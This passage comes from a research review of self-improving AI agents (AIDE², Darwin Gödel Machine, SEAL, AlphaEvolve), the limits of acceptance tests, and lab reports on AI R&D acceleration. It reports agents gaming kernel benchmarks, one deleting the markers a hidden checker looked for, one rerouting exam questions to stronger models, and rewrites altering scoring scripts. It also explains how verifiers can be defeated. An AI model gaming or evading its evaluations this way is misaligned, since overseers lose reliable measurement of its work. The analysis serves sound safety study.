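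In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's human-designed agent. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The private scores affected which rewrites were accepted, since about a quarter of the rejected versions that ran successfully had beaten the current best on the public score. But the accepted gains averaged only about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by luck.

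The final version, AIDE₈₅, divides its attempts among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. It usually picks the style with the highest score, which is a measure of how well the style has done plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried. A small piece of code computes these scores, but it only decides which draft to work on next, and the language model still writes the solution. Every five steps, the agent also tries a different style on its best solution so far. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which makes them up to about 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for further attempts. Some additions had no effect, such as a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, which never changed which solution the agent chose.

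Srikanth and colleagues tested versions 0, 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Benchmark | Version 0 | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
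| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both later versions clearly beat the first one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, version 85 is within about one standard error of the human-designed agent, so those two results are closer to a tie. On weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search, both later versions found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts. The other two agents found a comparable one at most once.

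The rate of score-gaming also fell. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and then put the results into code that trains neural networks. They counted a kernel as gaming if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of its speed-up in the training code. The rate dropped from 55% for version 0 to 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. With only 38 cases, the gap between version 85 and the human-designed agent is about three kernels. The definition also covers agents that tuned a kernel too closely to the test without trying to game it. Version 85 adds a reminder to every request for code that hidden data will decide the score, which may have helped, but the experiment does not identify which rewrites were responsible.

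Another change, in version 85, fixed one task's private scoring script, which had failed every test case if a single case crashed. The fix was useful, but it means that a rewrite could alter how part of the hidden evaluation worked.

The same human-designed agent wrote all the rewrites during the eight days, so the run shows a fixed improver producing better research agents. To test whether one of those agents was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues put version 47 in the outer role, in what they call an ignition test. Version 47 and the human-designed agent each made three 50-step runs, all starting with version 47 as the agent to improve. The average final scores were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-designed agent. Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the human-designed agent took about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.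 They also cannot tell which parts of the discovered agents explain their performance.

### How much recursive gain the experiments show

Only Hyperagents and the ignition test compare an improver with its predecessor on the same starting agent. Their results differ, probably in large part because they began with different improvers. A crude improver that keeps no records of its own can improve easily by adding a memory and a log of scores, while Weco had already spent two years engineering its outer agent. Self-rewriting can evidently make a poor improver competent, but there is no good evidence yet that it can make a competent improver better.

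The samples are too small to settle the second point. The ignition test had three runs on each side. Even the most one-sided result possible, with every run of one improver beating every run of the other, would occur by chance one time in ten, counting both directions, if the improvers were equally good. Hyperagents had five runs per method. In an exact version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used, five pairs can give a probability below 0.05 only if all five favour the same method. Their transfer result is therefore consistent as well as large, but it covers one new task.

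Neither experiment measures whether the gains compound. Testing this would take at least three improvers from successive stages of one run, all working on the same agent. Running each improver ten times would mean 30 runs, five times as many as in the ignition test, which Srikanth and colleagues already considered too costly to extend.

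## What an acceptance test can guarantee

AIDE² may have accepted one or two of its seven rewrites by luck. A Gödel machine with true axioms would never accept a rewrite by luck, but it might never accept one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues put both kinds of acceptance test into one model and ask whether any automatic test could avoid both errors.

In the model, an agent is a program p and a proposed rewrite is another program q. Each program has a true score, J, which measures what its designers care about, even if no one can calculate it. An acceptance test is a program V that receives the code of p and q, always finishes, and accepts or rejects the rewrite. The rewrite is an improvement if J(q) > J(p).

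A test is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get on its own, since a test that rejects everything is sound and a test that accepts everything is complete.

### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

No test is both sound and complete. The proof uses a very simple true score: J is 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and J is 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its true score is 0. Now suppose that someone offers a test V that is sound and complete. We can write this program:

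```
q:
    run V on p and the code of q
    if V accepts, output 0
    if V rejects, output 1
```

The program q uses its own code as data. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, for much the same reason that a program can print its own code. Because V always finishes, q does too.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

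The argument works for almost any true score, such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in some environment. The score only has to depend on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and one possible behavior has to score higher than another. The program q then uses the lower-scoring behavior if V accepts it and the higher-scoring one if V rejects it.

### Rice's theorem, randomness and secrecy

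For a fixed p, whether q is better than p depends only on what q computes, so Rice's theorem already implies that no test can always answer this question correctly, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof also constructs a program that defeats a given test by working out the test's verdict in advance. An agent that learns what a benchmark rewards, and does that instead of the intended task, exploits its test in a less extreme way.

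The construction also applies to a task that looks easier, in which a searcher receives a program that lists proposed rewrites, may read that program's code, and needs to return only one improvement if the list contains any. The searcher fails on a list that starts with a program q and then repeats p forever, where q outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, q is not an improvement. If it returns p or nothing, it has missed an improvement, q.

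Making the verdict random doesn't help. Suppose a test uses coin tosses, finishes however the coins land, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third for every pair of programs. For any given pair, there is then a limit to how many tosses the test can make. A deterministic program could therefore run the test on every possible sequence of tosses and accept q if the probability of acceptance is at least one half. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out, so the random test cannot exist either.

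Keeping V's code secret helps in practice, because an agent that cannot read the code cannot deliberately write q. But q still exists and V would still fail on it, so V has no guarantee that covers all programs. The protection also weakens as the agent learns which rewrites V accepts. A test that changes with experience also lacks a guarantee for all programs, because in each of its states it fails on a different q.

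The theorems cover only computable procedures, so they don't apply to a test that consults a person. It doesn't follow that human reviewers are sound or complete.

### Why a proof-based test misses infinitely many improvements

A test that accepts q only with a valid proof that J(q) > J(p) is sound, as long as its axioms prove only true statements. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind, although it requires a stronger proof, that making the rewrite is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber acknowledged that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such improvements.

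A computer can list every pair (p, q) that a proof-based test would accept by checking all possible proofs one after another. But no computer can list every true improvement. Suppose one could, and let q be a program that outputs 1. To find out whether some program p ever outputs 1, we could run p while reading the list. Either p would output 1 or, if p never does, q would be an improvement on p and the pair (p, q) would appear on the list. This would solve a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever finishes, which no program can answer in general.

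The test must miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could complete its list by adding the missing pairs by hand, but no complete list is possible. Stronger axioms would let the test accept more improvements, but it would still miss infinitely many. This argument is separate from the Löbian obstacle, which concerns trust in a successor's future proofs.

The result is that infinitely many useful rewrites are unprovable, which doesn't imply that most are. We can't infer from it what share of the useful rewrites an engineer might think of are unprovable.

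### What a time limit restores

Engineers usually test programs under a time limit. The bounded score, J_T, is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system also considers only a fixed number of proposals, B, and limits the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run each proposal for up to T steps and return the first one with a higher bounded score than p. This search always finishes. It returns only rewrites that raise the bounded score, and it finds one if any of the B proposals does so.

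The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search to compute the verdict. The search takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

Both guarantees apply only to the bounded score. If the true score includes answers that take longer than T steps, a rewrite can raise the bounded score while lowering the true score.

### Five updates that each raise the measured score

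Moser and colleagues construct a series of such rewrites. The agent has ten tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within the time limit. The first version solves all ten, but each one just after the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast on one task but causes it to fail another that it used to solve slowly.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
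|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all five updates. No program here predicts the test's verdict or tries to cheat, and all the measurements are correct. Checking for losses on tasks the agent had already solved would not help either, because the tasks it lost had never been counted as solved.

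Rerunning the versions with a longer time limit exposes the drift, since version 0 would then score 10 and version 5 only 5. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed limit for routine tests and occasionally testing with a larger one, which must be long enough for the slow answers to finish. They do not say how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

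An agent can improve its score on a simplified version of a benchmark while getting worse on the full benchmark. In one run on a genomics task in *The Little Scientist* (2026), an agent's score on a small proxy test kept improving, while its score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. This was the steepest such fall in the experiments, so it doesn't show how common these falls are.

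### Where actual systems fit the model

The impossibility theorems describe worst cases, so they don't imply that self-improvement fails or that a useful test is impossible for a restricted kind of rewrite. They also don't apply to most coding agents, because these agents' tests have time limits and their searches have budgets. Zhang and colleagues, for example, imposed both on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The drift construction is more relevant to such systems. SICA's five-minute limit rewarded speed as well as skill, and a second test with a longer limit would show how much of its gain came from speed.

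The guarantee for bounded testing also requires the exact bounded score, but real testers estimate an agent's success rate from a few dozen tasks. Suppose four rewrites are exactly as good as the current version, and chance shifts each one's measured gain independently, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will appear about 6 points better than the current version, and a rule that accepts any higher score will usually accept it.

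Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the loop used the same 16 tasks throughout, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The stricter acceptance rules they tried did no better over whole runs than keeping the highest scorer. A false improvement can also do lasting damage because, as Srikanth and colleagues point out, later rewrites build on it.

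In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu and colleagues aim for soundness with high probability. They limit the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement to, say, 5%, and divide that 5% among all future tests. The kth test may use 5% / (k(k+1)), which is 2.5% for the first and 0.83% for the second, and the total never exceeds 5%.

Wu and colleagues tried this on settings for a numerical integration program, where they knew the exact score of each setting. A quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding the statistical test reduced that share to zero and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it took about nine times as many evaluations. When the program had to be more accurate, the quick check made no mistakes and the extra evaluations had no benefit.

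This kind of soundness also reduces completeness, because later tests require stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues calculated that a real gain of one particular size had a 29% chance of being accepted at a fixed 5% error level, but only a 5% chance at the stricter level left for the tenth test. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a similar conflict in tests that classify rewrites as safe or unsafe using features that the two groups partly share. If such a test may accept an average of one unsafe rewrite across a million proposals, it can accept only about 87 safe ones. A sound verifier that could prove half of the safe rewrites safe would not have this limit.

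A statistical test can also set a ceiling on the agent's score. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test that requires gains on failed tasks to outweigh the largest permitted loss on solved ones, plus measurement error. Suppose the agent fails 8% of its tasks, the test permits an average change of 5 points on the rest, and measurement error is 3 points. The test cannot approve anything once the agent's score reaches 100 − 0.92 × 5 − 3 = 92.4%, even if better versions exist. The paper shows that a test can go beyond this ceiling if it measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss.

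### How much a hidden evaluation helps

Hidden evaluations correspond to the secret test in the model. They make deliberate exploitation harder but provide no guarantee that holds for all programs. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that the checker searched for, even though the checker's code was hidden. In AIDE², the evaluation was only partly hidden because the outer agent could read earlier private scores.

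Keeping the evaluation out of the agent's control can still help a great deal. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Atari games, along with the tests for those programs. GPT-5.5's programs passed all the tests it wrote for them but lost every game of Pong 21–0. In Breakout they averaged 7.4 points, compared with 30.5 for a human player.

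Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test that compared each new program with the current one. The model learned only whether its program was accepted. GPT-5.5's average in Breakout rose to 15.2, but it was only 8.3 when the model could also see the hidden test's scores. The hidden test improved the results of all six models in this comparison, though revealing the scores made little or no difference for two of them. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each condition had three runs and the results differed widely between runs.

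This hidden test was not sound, because it also accepted programs that scored slightly worse than the current one. This allowance keeps good rewrites from being rejected by chance, but small losses can add up because each rewrite is compared only with the version before it. With an allowance of 5%, for example, ten accepted rewrites could lower the score by 40%. Occasionally comparing new versions with an early one would reveal the loss.

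## How much depends on the learned core, and agents that help to change it

Most of the self-rewriting agents of 2025 and 2026 kept the same language model, so their gains came from the scaffold. AI companies released a stronger model every few months, which anyone could put into an old scaffold. If a new model adds much more than a rewritten scaffold, an agent that cannot change its weights is limited to the smaller source of improvement.

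### Rewritten scaffolds compared with newer models

The SWE-bench team compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Unlike more elaborate scaffolds, it gives the model the full, unfiltered history of its work (*Inside the Scaffold*, 2026). In this scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a reported score of 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released nine months later, has a reported score of 69.6%. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) lists both scores but excludes both runs from its analysis because their task-by-task files contain errors. The newer model therefore added about 17 points, although it may also have memorized more of the answers.

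Rewriting has added less when it started from a reasonable scaffold. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run with GPT-5 mini gained 8 points on the same 500 tasks. Claude 3.7 scored about 7 points higher with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold than with mini-SWE-agent, though on a smaller set of tasks.

Bulut makes the comparison systematically, using 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Each run pairs a model with a scaffold, and the analysis splits its ability into parts:

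log-odds of solving a task = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The pair term covers whatever the separate model and scaffold terms leave unexplained, such as the effect of a scaffold that happens to suit one model. Bulut then calculates how much of the variance in ability (how widely the runs spread out) comes from each term.

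| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. In the second row, every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran at least two models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, gives a similar result.

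For a task that an average agent has a 50% chance of solving, the estimates in the second row imply that a model one standard deviation better would raise the chance to about 91%, compared with about 72% for a scaffold one standard deviation better. The shares are imprecise because there are only ten models and ten scaffolds. The 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%.

Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the fitting. For 36 new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Predicting the average score of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold gave no practical advantage.

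These shares depend on which systems people submitted. The runs date from October 2023 to September 2026. Models improved greatly over that period, while few people submit a scaffold that barely works. Runs from one month, with similar models and very different scaffolds, would give the scaffold a larger share. The analysis also covers only scaffolds that people have tried, so it can't show how much a better one might achieve.

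### Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

A strong model might need less help from its scaffold because it can plan, check its work and recover from errors by itself. SICA's small gains with o3-mini fit this explanation. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents. A simple agent that always builds on its best result nearly matched the best agent, which used a more complicated search. But both were well ahead of the other four, so the choice of strategy still mattered.

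*ResearchGym* (2026) tried other scaffolds on research tasks, running Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and found similar overall performance and bottlenecks. This is weak evidence about scaffolds alone, because the models changed too. It also modified its own scaffold to manage parallel experiments better, but this had only marginal effects.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the best evidence against shrinking gains. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, with several levels of difficulty. Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to their scaffold. The prediction held only at the easiest level, and only in one version of the analysis. At the next level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and changing the scaffold changed the score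 of Anthropic's Opus by up to 28 points.

Darzi and colleagues' search rewrote scaffolds in the same way for a weaker model, GPT-4o, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rewriting raised the odds of solving a Polyglot task by about 40% for both models.

A scaffold can also lead a strong model to choose a worse method. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents that try to reproduce published research by running its code. Where agents had tried both repairing the existing code and rewriting it, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents chose repairs in 82% of cases with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 49% with another scaffold, CORE-Agent. With Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4, each task was solved by at least one scaffold. Choosing the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results would therefore give a perfect score, but part of the gain would come from having several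 attempts.

Scaffold gains seem to shrink only when a model already does what the scaffold would add, or when it solves nearly everything on the benchmark. On harder tasks, the scaffold may become useful again. Even so, a scaffold contributes far less than a new model does, which gives developers a strong reason to use agents on the training process.

### AlphaEvolve and faster training

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which an agent can affect training. It can make the computation faster, change the data, or change the learning algorithm. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, worked mainly on speed.

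AlphaEvolve starts with a program in which people have marked the parts that may change, and an evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. A database stores earlier versions and their scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from a parent program and some other programs in the database. Gemini models propose edits to the parent, the evaluator scores the result, and AlphaEvolve adds the new version to the database. This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the program being revised is usually not the agent itself.

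One such program was a rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each matrix into tiles, and the fastest size depends on the matrix's shape. Google engineers collected shapes from actual use, ran the search on half of them and tested the rule on the rest. According to Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If so, the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. In a separate project, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

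The blog Vibe Agent Making cites the same savings and calls AlphaEvolve recursive self-improvement in production. Gemini did help to speed up the training of later Gemini models, but this loop is weak because a network that finishes training 1% sooner is no better at writing kernels. Google could use the saved time for more training, which would help slightly, but Chi and colleagues point out that a kernel stops getting faster once it reaches the limits of the hardware.

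### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

In June 2025 Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models). In SEAL, a model writes its own training examples, and in some experiments it also chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. The researchers call this output a self-edit.

In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes out what follows from it, as a student might make notes. A copy of the model trains on the notes and then answers questions without seeing the passage. SEAL has two nested loops:

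```
repeat for two rounds:
    for each passage:
        the model writes several sets of notes
        for each set of notes:                      (inner loop)
            train a copy of the model on the notes
            test the copy on questions, without the passage
        keep the notes that gave the best score
    train the model to write notes like those kept  (outer loop)
```

The inner loop stores the content of one passage in the weights. The outer loop makes the model better at writing material from which it can learn. For a model with 7 billion weights, Zweiger and colleagues reported these results on new passages:

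| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

The important comparison is between the third and fifth rows. Both use the same method of training on notes, but in the fifth the model has learned to write more useful notes, about as good as those of a much larger model. Note-writing is one part of the improver, and it got better as measured by how much the notes help a model trained on them. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would continue.

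In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its training settings and ways of varying the examples for simple visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it. Zweiger and colleagues used only a few puzzles, selected because they could be solved with a good choice of settings. The rise therefore shows that the model learned to choose settings, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on harder puzzles.

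When SEAL's researchers updated the same model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages fell, a problem that scaffold edits mostly avoid. An agent can add a note to a file without disturbing the other notes, but training on a new passage changes weights that also hold what the model learned before. The outer loop did not reward the model for preserving this knowledge because it scored each self-edit only on the current passage. Testing was also slow, since each self-edit required its own training run, which took 30 to 45 seconds even with this small model.

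The model in SEAL could not change the outer loop, the questions or the rule for deciding whether a self-edit was successful. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that a later Darwin Gödel Machine might rewrite the scripts that train its model, which would let the agent change more of the training process, but they did not try it.

### Whether agents change the learning algorithm

A better learning algorithm can benefit every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents can find one. It consists of ten research projects, each with its own method of producing or changing a trained model. Examples include teaching a language model to write code and removing weights from a trained network.

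An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 processor to read a project's code, edit it and try out ideas on an approximate test that takes little computing. It then submits the code without any weights it has trained. Chi and colleagues run that code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent cannot access. They run and score the project's original code the same way, so an agent can't win by using more computing.

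A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing, 0.1 matches the result of the original code, and 1 is a theoretically perfect result. The task of removing weights is scored by perplexity, which is 1 for a model that predicts every word with certainty and higher for worse models. A submission that lowers perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 30% of the logarithmic distance to a perfect perplexity of 1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

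In August 2026 Chi and colleagues reported 290 attempts by six systems, which used versions of GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Kimi K3. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, with Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. 124 of the attempts produced worse results than the original code. These scores look low partly because the top of the scale is impossible to reach. For example, no model can predict every word of a text. Without scores for human researchers, we also don't know how well an expert would do in four hours.

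Of the 263 submissions in which the agents changed anything, 122 changed how the model learns by editing the training objective, the update rule, the data or the signal for what counts as correct. These averaged 0.226. The other 141 adjusted only settings, training length, model capacity or the saving of intermediate versions, and averaged 0.126.

With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort mainly makes agents more willing to try such changes. That may be right, but the agents chose what to edit, and an agent that understood a project well may have been more likely both to change the algorithm and to do well for other reasons. It would be a better test to tell some agents to change the algorithm and others to leave it alone, all at the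 same effort level.

Chi and colleagues also mention autoresearch, a setup in which an agent can change anything in a single training file. The agent's edits amounted to a search over settings, and classical optimization programs did better. Evidently, an agent that is allowed to rewrite the training code won't necessarily design a new algorithm. But 122 submissions did change how a model learns, so agents of mid-2026 could do this at least some of the time.

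### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Inside the large AI companies, agents work on all three levels together with human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

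Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that it still implies that a researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that other METR staff disagree. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase, which the company also considers somewhat too high.

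Claude does best when people have already decided what to measure. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On an open research problem about supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one, compared with 23% for two people in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

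Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by September, one of several figures the company plans to publish regularly. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people still supervise it, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

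From August to October 2026, METR examined whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. It estimated that they were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

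METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI accounts for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check this judgement. Some acceleration seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

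By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work. It also found that AI had begun to automate some components of that work, with people still involved. But on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

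The two statements may be compatible. The News International describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Such help can be important without speeding up the whole process, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for long training runs. ABC News points out that companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from AI making any contribution to a process that runs without people. The October finding is more useful here because it answers a specific question about speed.

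### Trained networks and written replacements

In each of these cases, the new or changed core is a trained network. AlphaEvolve's kernel helped train Gemini faster, and SEAL gave an existing network new weights. When Claude writes code for Anthropic's next model, running that code produces another set of weights. Some agents in AI4AI-Bench rewrote a training objective, a written formula that scores a model's outputs, but that formula stays in the training code.

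Agents have sometimes replaced a learned component with ordinary code. Gödel Agent deleted its call to the language model and solved the Game of 24 with an exhaustive search, and the models that Guo and colleagues tested wrote programs to play Atari games. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, the most practical example, is a short function that scores each available machine for a waiting job, based on the processing power and memory the job would leave unused. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a rule that a neural network had learned, partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior.

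That rule contains a written score for comparing options, which makes it more like an explicit utility maximizer than the network it competed with, but it scores how well a job fits a machine and does not calculate expected utility over possible outcomes. These replacements were also possible because each task was narrow, with a few known quantities to compare or a complete set of rules. A bug report or a research question gives a programmer much less to work with. Even in these examples, a language model wrote the replacement and remained the improver.

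## Whether rewriting code produces explicit utility maximizers

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule contains a written score, but the score determines only which machine runs a waiting job. The table shows whether any of the main systems wrote down a goal for everything it did.

| System | What it could rewrite | What decided whether a rewrite stayed | Where the goal was | Could it change the goal? | What rewriting produced |
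|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the axioms | A proof that switching beats waiting | A formula in the axioms | Only with a proof based on the present formula | Nothing, since nobody has built a complete one |
| Eurisko | Its heuristics and much of its code | Track record, Worth and Lenat's judgement | The simulated game, the Worth numbers and Lenat's preferences | Partly: H59 raised its own Worth | Heuristics and fleet designs |
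| Success-story learners | Their policy, including how they changed it | Reward per step since each change | Reward from the environment | No | Adjusted policies |
| STOP | The improver | The highest meta-utility among the candidates | The researchers' utility functions | No, though some solutions exploited flaws in them | Search procedures |
| Gödel Agent | All its running code | The model's judgement, based on validation scores | An English instruction and a scoring function | Yes | Better solvers, calls to stronger models |
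| SICA | Its whole codebase | The highest utility so far | A formula in the outer loop | Unclear | Editing and search tools |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Whether the child could still edit code | A benchmark outside the agent | No | Editing tools, retries, a choice between patches |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver | A fixed outer program | Task scores outside the agent | No | Memory, a record of scores |
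| AIDE² | The inner research agent | The average private score | Partly hidden evaluations | Partly: one rewrite repaired a scoring script | A method for dividing up attempts, shorter prompts |
| SEAL | Its weights, through its own training data | Scores on questions after training | The researchers' questions | No | A model that writes more useful notes |

None of these systems wrote a utility function for its own goals and then used it to choose its actions. Several did write code that maximizes something, so whether rewriting produced explicit maximizers depends on how we define the term.

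### Three kinds of maximizer

Some systems start with a utility function that people gave them, such as a Gödel machine or the agents that Everitt and colleagues analysed. These designs cannot show how a program without a written goal would acquire a utility function.

Several times, rewriting has also produced search code that maximizes a score for one task. STOP's improvers are the best example, since they rank candidate programs with whatever utility function the caller supplies. If that function rewarded wrong answers, the same code would search for programs that give wrong answers. The search is explicit, but the caller sets the goal, which lasts for only one call. The exhaustive search that Gödel Agent wrote for the Game of 24 is similar, as is the code AIDE₈₅ uses to pick the next style of solution to try.

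The remaining possibility is a system that writes its own overall goals as a function and chooses actions to maximize it. To become one, a coding agent would first have to put numbers on everything that matters to its choices, such as working software, cost, honesty towards the user and its own upkeep. It would then have to replace the language model's choice of the next action with code that computes expected utilities from those numbers. Gödel Agent had the most freedom to make these changes, but it used that freedom to send exam questions to stronger models.

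### Omohundro's argument

*The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of economic theory, an explicit utility maximizer that keeps its beliefs in a separate probability distribution. Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving software, gave a talk that year, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), that applied the prediction to every starting design, including neural networks.

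The argument has five premises:

1. An intelligent system has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. It will want to improve its own code, because a better algorithm helps it at every later step.
3. A careless rewrite could change its goal, so it will first work out what its goal is and write it down.
4. Unless it behaves as if it maximized expected utility, it can lose resources for nothing.
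5. It will look for all such weaknesses in itself and remove them.

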